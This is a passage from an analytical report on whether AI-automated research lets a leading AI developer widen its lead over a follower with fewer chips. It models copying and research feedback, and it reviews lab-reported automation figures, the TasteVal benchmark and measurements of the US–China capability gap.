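The calibration also fits a tenfold compute ratio poorly. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so a tenfold shortage alone would leave the follower with about 32% of the leader's pace. But at the same capability and date, his follower's own research moves at only 13% of the leader's pace, which corresponds to 1.7% of the leader's compute. Either his follower has handicaps besides its chip shortage, or 81% overstates the role of copying for a follower with a tenth of the chips.

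The lag alone can't settle this. In another of Gan's cases, the follower is also six months behind but keeps pace entirely through its own research, so if the leader stopped, it would catch up in six months rather than 12.

### A constant lag with a growing gap

Suppose the leader gains 1.25 points a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while the follower gains a quarter as much from its own research and closes 10% of the gap each month by copying.

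- Resting gap: (1.25 − 0.31) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 9.4 points
- Calendar lag: 9.4 ÷ 1.25 = 7.5 months

If automation doubles the speed of research on both sides, the leader gains 2.5 points a month and the follower's own research yields 0.625.

- Resting gap: (2.5 − 0.625) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 18.8 points
- Calendar lag: 18.8 ÷ 2.5 = 7.5 months

The capability gap has doubled in points, but the follower is still 7.5 months behind. Whether the leader is pulling away therefore depends on whether the gap is measured in points or in months.

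The lag stays the same because it depends only on the two sides' relative speed and on δ:

calendar lag = (1 − a/ν) ÷ δ

Under this formula, there is also a limit to how far a chip advantage can lengthen the lag. If the leader researches ten times as fast as the follower, rather than four times, the lag grows from 7.5 months to 9. Even if the follower does no research, the lag settles at 10 months. Halving δ to 5% would have a much larger effect, raising the lag from 7.5 months to 15 and the original gap from 9.4 points to 18.8.

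Gan's simulations of possible restrictions give a similar ordering, although the sizes of the cuts differ. Halving diffusion raises the time the follower needs to catch a stopped leader from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it to 13.3. The simulations don't include the cost or feasibility of each restriction.

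### When copying can't keep up

The lag stays constant only if diffusion closes the same share of the gap every month. If leaks slow down, perhaps because the leader keeps its best models inside the company, δ falls and the lag grows to a new level. If δ keeps falling towards zero, the lag does not settle at a fixed level.

A leader can also advance faster than the follower can absorb what it copies. In the example, the follower gains about 0.94 points a month from copying before the acceleration and must gain about 1.9 afterwards. In the equation, this increase follows automatically because a wider gap leaves more to copy. But the follower still has to collect the data, reproduce the methods and train a new model.

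Suppose the follower can't copy more than 1.5 points of progress a month, however far behind it is. Its own research adds 0.625 points, for a total of 2.125, while the leader gains 2.5. The gap then grows by 0.375 points every month and never levels off, and the calendar lag grows by almost five days a month. Before the acceleration, the follower was copying less than its limit, so its past success at copying would not have revealed that limit.

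When feedback is strong, even a constant lag may offer little protection. In the diverging example above, the leader's software efficiency rises almost 5,000-fold in the ten months before the end of the third year. A follower whose lag had stayed at ten months would then have software thousands of times less efficient than the leader's.

### Research and copying together

Putting copying into the small model makes it possible to compare its effect with that of research feedback. Measure the software gap in doublings and let the follower close 10% of it each month, with λ, β and the growth of compute as before. At the resting point, the leader's software progress equals the follower's own progress plus what it copies. A tenfold chip advantage then gives these long-run results:

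| Research labour | Software ratio without copying | Software ratio with copying | Effective-compute ratio with copying | Lag in effective compute with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human | 4 | 1.2 | 12 | 21 months |
| Half automated | 19 | 1.7 | 17 | 16 months |
| Fully automated | 1,000 | 4.5 | 45 | 12 months |

A fast follower eliminates nearly all of the leader's software advantage by copying, but automation still widens the gap in effective compute from 12 to 45.

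Meanwhile the follower's lag shrinks from 21 months to 12. Chips can't be copied, so the follower still has only a tenth of the leader's. But as software progress speeds up, the same tenfold shortage equals fewer months of overall progress. The lag can therefore fall while the gap grows, even if the follower gets no better access to chips or to the leader's methods.

The values in the right-hand columns depend strongly on the rate of copying. If the follower closes 5% of the software gap each month instead of 10%, full automation gives the leader 14 times the follower's software efficiency rather than 4.5 times. The calculation assumes that methods the leader develops with ten times the chips work equally well for the follower. If they work better at scale, the follower gains less from copying them.

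### Explosive growth and a diverging lead

Economists have derived several conditions under which AI research would accelerate without end. These conditions concern a single stream of progress rather than a leader and a follower, but some match the threshold rφ = 1.

Cunningham and colleagues add up the loops through which today's software efficiency affects the amount of further progress. In the small model there are two. Existing efficiency affects further progress directly, with strength 1 − β, and it also increases research input, with strength λφ. Cunningham and colleagues' condition is that the total exceeds 1:

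(1 − β) + λφ > 1

The condition simplifies to λφ > β, or rφ > 1. If rφ is below 1, growth slows down unless outside inputs such as chips increase. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and above 1 growth accelerates on its own. The condition can hold for a while and then fail when a bottleneck appears. In that case, a leader's advantage over a follower would grow at an accelerating rate for a time and then settle.

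Tadepalli's condition has two parts, which correspond to the supply of AI labour and the shortage of people. His model doesn't include experiment compute, so doubling the efficiency of AI researchers doubles the supply of AI labour. That means φ is 1 and the first part is r > 1. Forethought uses the same threshold for research that AI has fully automated. Tadepalli's second part requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough that people don't hold up progress.

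If the second part fails, people become the bottleneck and extra chips eventually stop helping. In the small model, s falls to zero, so the long-run software ratio between two sides with equal numbers of researchers is k^0 = 1. The leader then loses its software advantage even if the other side copies nothing, and keeps only its tenfold chip advantage.

The broadest condition comes from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. It models the economy as a network of research sectors, in which a discovery in one sector makes research in others more productive. For instance, better software might help to design better chips, which in turn help to develop better software. The model also has an economic loop, because higher output pays for more research.

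Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that growth becomes infinite in the model. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

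Their condition for explosive growth is easier to meet than rφ > 1 because hardware progress and extra investment can help software research sustain the acceleration. Explosive growth therefore doesn't necessarily mean a diverging lead. Suppose rφ is below 1 and both sides' chip stocks grow explosively, with the leader always holding ten times as many chips. Progress explodes on both sides, but the software ratio can't exceed k^(rs/(1−rφ)). The lead could diverge through the economic loop if the leader reinvested more successfully than the follower, but then the chip ratio itself would be growing.

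A fixed compute ratio can therefore produce an endlessly growing lead only if the part of the feedback that works without adding chips is strong enough. Evidence that AI is speeding up the whole economy, or even that AI progress has become explosive, wouldn't show that it is.

### Which quantities the three positions dispute

The leader's advantage can grow without end only if rφ is above 1, which requires good returns to research and feedback that reaches experiments as well as labour. It also requires either a low δ for the methods that matter or a follower with limited capacity to copy. The weaker claim that automation enlarges the lead requires only that r is positive and that s or φ rises. Anthropic's hope for an American lead of 12 to 24 months is compatible with this weaker claim, because a fixed chip ratio can produce a lead of that length without runaway feedback.

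People who expect the gap to level off argue for lower values of r and φ. If ideas quickly get harder to find, β is high and r is low. If researchers need large experiments that better software can't run with less compute, φ stays well below 1 even after full automation. Tasks that only people can do keep both s and φ low. But a gap that levels off can still be large. With r = 1.2 and full automation, the gap can have a limit and the leader's software can still become 1,000 times as efficient as the follower's.

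Those who expect followers to keep pace dispute δ. Fast copying can keep the lag short even when the leader's research is going well, so their view doesn't depend on steeply diminishing returns to research. But copying must speed up in step with the leader and extend to the models and methods the leader uses internally. Even then, their claim is more likely to hold if the gap is measured in months rather than in points or effective compute, because a follower can stay 7.5 months behind while the progress made in that time keeps growing.

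## How strong the research feedback is so far

Whether a lead levels off or grows without end depends on rφ, the returns to research (r) multiplied by the strength of the feedback from better software to more research (φ). No laboratory publishes either number. Laboratories do publish figures on how much work their models do, but estimating the pace of progress from those figures takes several uncertain steps.

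### The work that AI systems do

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure is based on the number of lines, regardless of their quality.

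A test that Anthropic repeats with every new model is closer to research. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The size of the 52-times speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code left, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more informative, but only for work where someone has already set the goal and how to measure it.

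OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research, including jobs that would take a skilled researcher days. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, the agents' total running time had been below total human working time. But an agent doesn't necessarily produce as much in eight hours as a person would. Over the previous six months, researchers had also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

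Anthropic's figure for the hardest work looks better. On its most open-ended programming tasks, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. The two companies sort tasks and count successes differently, so their results may not conflict. Both used an AI classifier to score the results.

Agents can also run a whole project if people set it up well. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the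 problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Agents did less well in an outside test reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), which gave them research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that an agent can complete every step of a project without producing research that specialists accept.

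### Who chooses the next step

To take over research, AI systems also have to choose what to try. Anthropic found moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It was better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

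The 129 moments were ones where a person had gone wrong. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is evidence of better judgement, but the 64% figure doesn't mean that Claude chooses better than Anthropic's researchers.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, compared with under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Even if the ratings are right, the figure measures how the company divides its work, not how much more research it gets done.

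OpenAI's breakdown of its agents' output by type of research activity is consistent with people making most of the important choices. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the output. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

### From faster tasks to faster progress

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

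METR's best-known result on this subject comes from a 2025 trial, which found that the AI tools of early that year made experienced open-source developers less productive. That result is now mainly of historical interest. In METR's 2026 follow-up survey, technical workers reported that AI multiplied their productivity by 1.4 to 2. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite both studies, consider the upward trend clear but the size of the gain hard to interpret.

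Even if Anthropic's researchers produce four times as much, its algorithms don't improve four times as fast. Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to do that, so we shouldn't count the fixes as four years of saved research labour. The staff survey tried to avoid this problem by asking only about projects that people would have worked on anyway.

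The parts of a project that AI doesn't speed up also limit how much time it can save. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the project goes about 3.6 times as fast. If AI did that 80% instantly, the project would still go only five times as fast. This problem has already appeared at Anthropic, where human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, and employees now have more ideas than the company can pursue.

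Labour is also only one of the things research needs. A 2024 Epoch AI estimate put researchers' pay at around a third of the cost of developing a model. If that share is a fair guide to labour's importance, making each researcher four times as productive with the same chips gives 4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6 times as much research effort. With the small model's allowance for duplicated work (λ = 0.6), algorithmic progress could then be only 1.6^0.6 ≈ 1.3 times as fast. This calculation is rough because labour's importance could change a great deal when there is four times as much of it.

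Research wouldn't necessarily keep accelerating if Claude never acquired good judgement about it. Anthropic argues that its evidence "still implies compounding acceleration" in that case, because people can concentrate on the small fraction of work that consists of setting directions. But if people must do 5% of the work, AI can make the whole at most 20 times as fast, however good it becomes at the other 95%. That would be an enormous one-time gain. For the acceleration to continue, AI has to keep reducing the share that needs people, or people have to become much faster at that share.

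### Has progress sped up?

Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its progress that it could attribute to AI. This finding deserves more weight than most of the company's figures, because Anthropic has better data than any outsider and no obvious reason to play down Claude's contribution. The finding doesn't rule out a smaller effect, such as a 30% speed-up, which would also fit the staff survey.

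Outsiders can use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to check AI progress without relying on laboratories' own accounts. The best score has risen at a steady rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024, even as AI's role in research has grown enormously. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), similarly reads OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as flat.

Progress can hold steady even if AI feedback is speeding up research. If ideas are getting harder to find, research effort has to grow just to keep progress at the same rate. AI might be supplying some of that growth, and progress might have slowed without it. A steady trend is therefore evidence mainly against feedback strong enough to outpace the rising difficulty.

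Anthropic points out that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. But American companies also moved much of their compute into reinforcement learning in these years, which could have produced the same acceleration even if people had done all the research.

Laboratory heads describe the situation in stronger terms. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". OpenAI says many of its staff have the impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", though it expects the overall pace to rise by less than its figures on code and experiments suggest. Amodei's claim is compatible with Epoch AI's straight trend, because a loop can exist without being strong enough to accelerate progress by itself.

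OpenAI's experiment counts show how hard it is to separate the effect of AI agents from the effect of more compute. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, as researchers used agents more. But OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot since 2025, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without agents.

### What a doubling of research buys

The other factor in rφ is r, the returns to research, which can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. For example, Forethought cites an analysis in which the median class of algorithms became 28% more efficient per year on large problems. Research input, measured by the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, grew by about 7% a year, so r is about 4 (28 ÷ 7).

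The report, by Eth and Davidson, sets this rough figure beside Epoch AI's more careful estimates for particular fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a class of logic problems) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these to frontier AI. Epoch AI estimated research input there by counting the people who had published in the field, and it put r between 0.8 and 2.4. That range doesn't include the uncertainty about whether the number of authors is a good measure of research input.

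Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates by judgement. The estimates mostly measure how efficiently developers can train a model to a fixed standard. They leave out improvements made after training, such as better scaffolding, and abilities that older models didn't have. Counting either one might double r, which led Eth and Davidson to a best guess of 1 to 4.

They lowered the range for r again, to between 0.5 and 2, for research on a fixed stock of chips. Compute grew throughout the period the data cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more and larger experiments. The lower range is also better for judging a leader's advantage. Both sides' chip stocks keep growing in that case, but the small model already counts chips as part of research input, so an r that includes their effect would count them twice.

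Values of r below 1 can still produce a burst of progress. In Forethought's example, AI has just taken over all research, and software's capacity doubles in the first month. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold within a year. A leader that reached full automation a year before its rival could therefore gain a large advantage even though its progress was slowing.

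### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether AI research already sustains its own acceleration, which requires rφ to be above 1. They split φ into two steps: more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI does more research. The condition then reads

return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from efficiency > 1

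The return to research is r, and the product of the other two quantities is φ. Separating r from φ is useful because capability, unlike software efficiency, has a public scale.

The team measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Results from past models suggest that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, doubling software efficiency also adds about 4.5 points. In the formula's units, the last quantity is therefore about 6.5.

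One estimate of the return to research, r, uses an older figure that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Laboratory staff and experiment compute are also estimated to roughly triple each year, so r is 1.

They have almost no evidence on the middle quantity, so they calculate how large it would have to be. Each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

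To compare this threshold with experience, the team starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with Claude Code in February 2025. There was no conclusive evidence then that AI made engineers more productive. By the time of Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain. That works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration.

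On these assumptions, meeting the condition would have required AI to make researchers about ten times as productive over the same 16 points. The team considers even a fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, that gain would raise effort by only about 3% per point. The top of METR's survey range, a doubling of productivity, would give about 4% per point if it applied to all research effort over the same 16 points.

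### How firm is the verdict?

The threshold depends on the speed of algorithmic progress, and published estimates of that speed vary widely. The table changes only this speed and keeps the assumption that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research (r) | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 0.18 |
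| 3 times (the team's choice) | 1 | 0.15 |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 0.14 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 0.07 |

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the two lowest rates, for small and frontier-scale training. The highest, an Epoch AI estimate, covers everything developers do to improve a model, including work after the initial training. If the Epoch AI rate is right and research effort only triples each year, the estimated gain of 0.09 is already above the threshold.

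Research effort may more than triple. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues infer that research effort is now growing much faster than they assumed. If algorithmic progress hasn't sped up to match, r is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 0.15.

The 9% is also an average since early 2025, whereas the condition concerns the gain from the next point. If Claude gave no help for the first eight of those 16 points and the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight, the recent gain would be 4^(1/8) ≈ 1.19, or 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Nobody knows how the gain was distributed, but the team thinks the effect of each point is probably increasing and doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

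The calculation uses a survey answer that is probably too high, which strengthens the conclusion that the loop was too weak over the past two years. But it also uses an average that may hide a recent rise, so it is weaker evidence that the loop is still too weak.

The calibration leaves out the economic loop, which doesn't matter when the compute ratio is fixed. More importantly, it leaves out the fact that some algorithms work better at larger scale. In an extreme case described in the paper's appendix, better algorithms help only until they match the amount of training compute, and further improvements are useless until the developer gets more chips. If both sides had all the algorithms they could use, their capabilities would differ by the square of their compute ratio. A leader with ten times the compute would be 100 times as capable on that scale, but its advantage would then stop growing.

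The team also leaves research taste to future work.

### Measuring experimental judgement

In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn measured part of research taste: how well a model designs and interprets experiments once someone else has chosen the problem. They wrote eight research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models, and kept the details secret so that developers couldn't train on them.

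The model under test describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the result. The model then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of chip time or five days have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

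They scored each model by how much chip time it needed compared with an expert. If the expert used 20 hours of chip time to reach a certain result and the model used 10, the model's compute multiplier was 2. GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model they tested, reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost.

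Most of that rise was recent. The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and every three months after that. The confidence interval for the recent doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, so the acceleration seems reliable for this set of tasks.

Other results from the same experiments show no such break. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much chip time they used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Since the end of 2025, models have therefore become much faster at matching an expert's result, but improvement in their final results has not sped up similarly. Their ability to predict an experiment's outcome also improved gradually and, on its present trend, would not come close to the limit set by random variation until 2030.

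The models still made mistakes that good researchers avoid. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but none of the human submissions did either, so the tasks may not require inventions.

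The tasks also come with a quick and reliable score, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The two models lost a similar proportion, which suggests that hiding the scoring method lowers models' judgement more than it changes how fast judgement improves from one model to the next.

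### What better judgement does to the condition

Since the break, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points. Each point therefore makes experiment compute about 15% more productive (ln 2 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 0.151), almost exactly the gain that Cunningham and colleagues require for all research effort. Jaffe and Sherburn add this effect to the team's model, in which a more capable AI helps only by getting more research work out of each unit of inference compute. The condition then becomes, in effect,

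experiment share × 0.151 + AI-researcher share × γ > 0.154

The shares are fractions of research spending. γ (gamma) measures how much more work an AI researcher does on the same compute when capability rises by one ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it is between 0.15 and 0.3 by combining two older studies that used different tasks and models. Money spent on human researchers adds nothing to the left side because, in this model, better AI doesn't make that spending more productive.

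| Experiments' share of research spending | γ needed if AI does all research | γ needed if people keep a third of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.47 |

If AI directs all the research and no money goes to people, the loop sustains itself over most of the plausible range of γ. If a third of spending goes to people, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. A third is a realistic share for people, given the older estimate of researchers' pay. Laboratories probably spend more than 30% on experiments, since final training runs take a small part of their R&D compute. So even with TasteVal's rapid improvement, the loop probably doesn't sustain itself as long as people do much of the research.

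The 0.151 estimate is uncertain. The confidence interval for the doubling runs from 3.1 to 8.8 ECI points, which corresponds to gains between 0.22 and 0.08 per point. The estimate also comes from small tasks on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn assume that judgement improves just as fast in frontier research, where experiments are far larger and many run in parallel. They didn't measure how well models choose problems. If that skill improves more slowly, the calculation is too optimistic about automation.

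They made a similar substitution in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. This raised the chance from 51% to 88% that better taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. They call both exercises naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

### What this implies for a leader and a follower

A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still enlarge a lead. Cunningham and colleagues' figures give r = 1 and φ ≈ 0.56 (a research gain of 0.087 per point, multiplied by 6.5). With these values, the formula for the long-run software ratio gives the leader software about 14 times as efficient as the follower's, compared with 3.2 times without feedback. This assumes a tenfold compute ratio and research that depends on chips only through experiments (s = 0.5). If labour is only a third of research effort, φ falls to about 0.19 and the ratio to 4. Neither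 the 14 nor the 4 accounts for copying, which could remove most of the difference.

This calculation also assumes that the feedback is equally strong on both sides, which nobody has measured. Nearly all the figures describe one leading company at a time. A fourfold productivity gain at Anthropic widens its lead if a follower has gained nothing, but has little immediate effect on that lead if the follower's researchers have gained as much. Chinese laboratories say AI is speeding up their research too, but they have published no comparable measurements.

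TasteVal at least applies the same test to models from both countries. Jaffe and Sherburn included the Chinese models Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, though they fitted their trends only to models that were at the frontier when released. Such a test can compare two models' judgement but can't measure how much a laboratory gains from using them, because that also depends on how many copies it can run and what its people do.

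More chips might also improve the judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, which raised total costs by 53% and made it an estimated 1.38 times as efficient with chip time. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is also consistent with no gain or a loss. If the effect is real, a leader can use spare chips to choose better experiments as well as run more of them. But when each experiment depends on the last, ten times the chips won't complete the series ten times as fast, and a follower with an equally good model may lose less time than the chip ratio suggests.

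A leader's own safety rules can reduce its advantage too. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted research with Astra, a model it thought might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the chips it allocated to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59%, and most of that compute went to other models. OpenAI lost little research compute and had as many chips relative to any rival as before, but for a time it couldn't use its newest models as freely in research.

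Most of this evidence comes from companies describing themselves. Fortune (2026) called OpenAI's account "unusually granular", and both OpenAI and Anthropic state many of the weaknesses in their own figures, but the companies choose what to count and when to publish it. Toner and colleagues found that public knowledge of automated research depends almost entirely on such "patchy, voluntary releases". Independent benchmarks avoid that problem, but Chan and colleagues warn that they may not reflect how far laboratories have automated their work.

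## Whether the gap is widening, and what would show the cause

Every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 came from the United States. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that time, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months and eight ECI points since January 2026.

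Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The same shortfall can look like four months or eight because the top score rises in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

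Official evaluations from 2026 disagree about the size of the lag. The UK's AI Security Institute found the best Chinese open models four to seven months behind, a smaller gap than in 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. However, the institute's study covered only cyber skills. A US government study released in May found a gap similar to the eight to ten months that Tveit Ihle had measured on private tests, the Hindustan Times reports.

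Even for a single model, the size of the gap depends on the test. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) compared Kimi K3 with American models just after Kimi K3's release in July. Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems. It was four to five months behind on the ECI, based on scaling01's own estimate of its score. If past trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never on the ECI.

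thezvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, treats an open model's benchmark results as a ceiling on its real ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a figure that news reports have since quoted as a general one, although it comes from Epoch AI's separate cyber index.

| Chinese models | Basis of comparison | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
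| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | ECI, with an estimated score | 4.4–5.3 | scaling01 |
| GLM-5.2 | Public release dates, leaving out Mythos-class models | 4–7 | thezvi |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber tests | 6–7 | Barry |
| Models before GLM-5.2 | Private tests | 8–10 | Hindustan Times |

The newest figures also conflict. In October 2026, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the American lead fell from 15% earlier in the year to 9% in May and then to 3%. In late November, Tom's Hardware put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. That is a 38% lead, compared with Fable 5's lead of about 17% over GLM-5.2 in June. But Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime, and Chinese models did worse on some of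 the new ones.

### Closing and widening at once

Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% gap comes from a single benchmark, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. Percentage gaps between scores shrink on any test as both sides approach full marks. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, a gap of about 14% when measured by points lost. SemiAnalysis warns against measuring all historical models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the era in which it was designed.

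Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concludes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. It reports that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025 and that Anthropic's best model led by 2.7% in March 2026. Epoch AI did not find that the lead changed hands. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models during 2025, but in Epoch AI's data GPT-5.2 was about seven points ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 at the end of that year.

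Some Chinese executives have been more pessimistic about the gap than the headlines. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, as saying the gap may be "actually widening". Anthropic also cites Chinese executives who worry that a compute shortage will leave them further behind, but Anthropic has reason to emphasise such remarks because it wants tighter chip controls.

In June 2026 Tang sounded much more confident. Elon Musk had expected China to have a rival to Fable 5 early in 2027, and Tang replied that it wouldn't take that long (Shen, *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*, 2026). Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that Tang forecast a model on a par with Fable before the first quarter of 2027.

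Tang's two statements are compatible. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, so a Chinese model that matched it at the end of December would trail it by almost seven months, which is the average lag since 2023. If American progress sped up, China could keep matching each American model after the same lag and still fall further behind in points.

### Was the compute ratio fixed?

We can attribute a change in the lag to research feedback only if we know the compute ratio stayed the same. Published estimates do not form a consistent series.

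| Period | What the estimate compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Shares of the world's advanced AI chips (AI Futures Project) | 5 times |
| 2025 | Total national capacity, in a chart by RAND | 6.4 times |
| 2025 | Total national capacity, in the text by RAND | About 10 times |
| 2026 | National computing power, reported by 80,000 Hours | About 16 times |
| 2026 | Nvidia's output against Huawei's, cited by Anthropic | 25 times |
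| 2027 | Nvidia's expected output against Huawei's, cited by Anthropic | 50 times |

The large growth in the American advantage from the top of the table to the bottom may reflect differences in what the figures count. The Nvidia and Huawei figures cover new production, not the chips each country already has, and they leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy or rent. Anthropic also cites an estimate that the US would have about 11 times China's total compute if Washington tightens its controls. That is lower than the 16 times reported for the present, so the studies must be counting different things.

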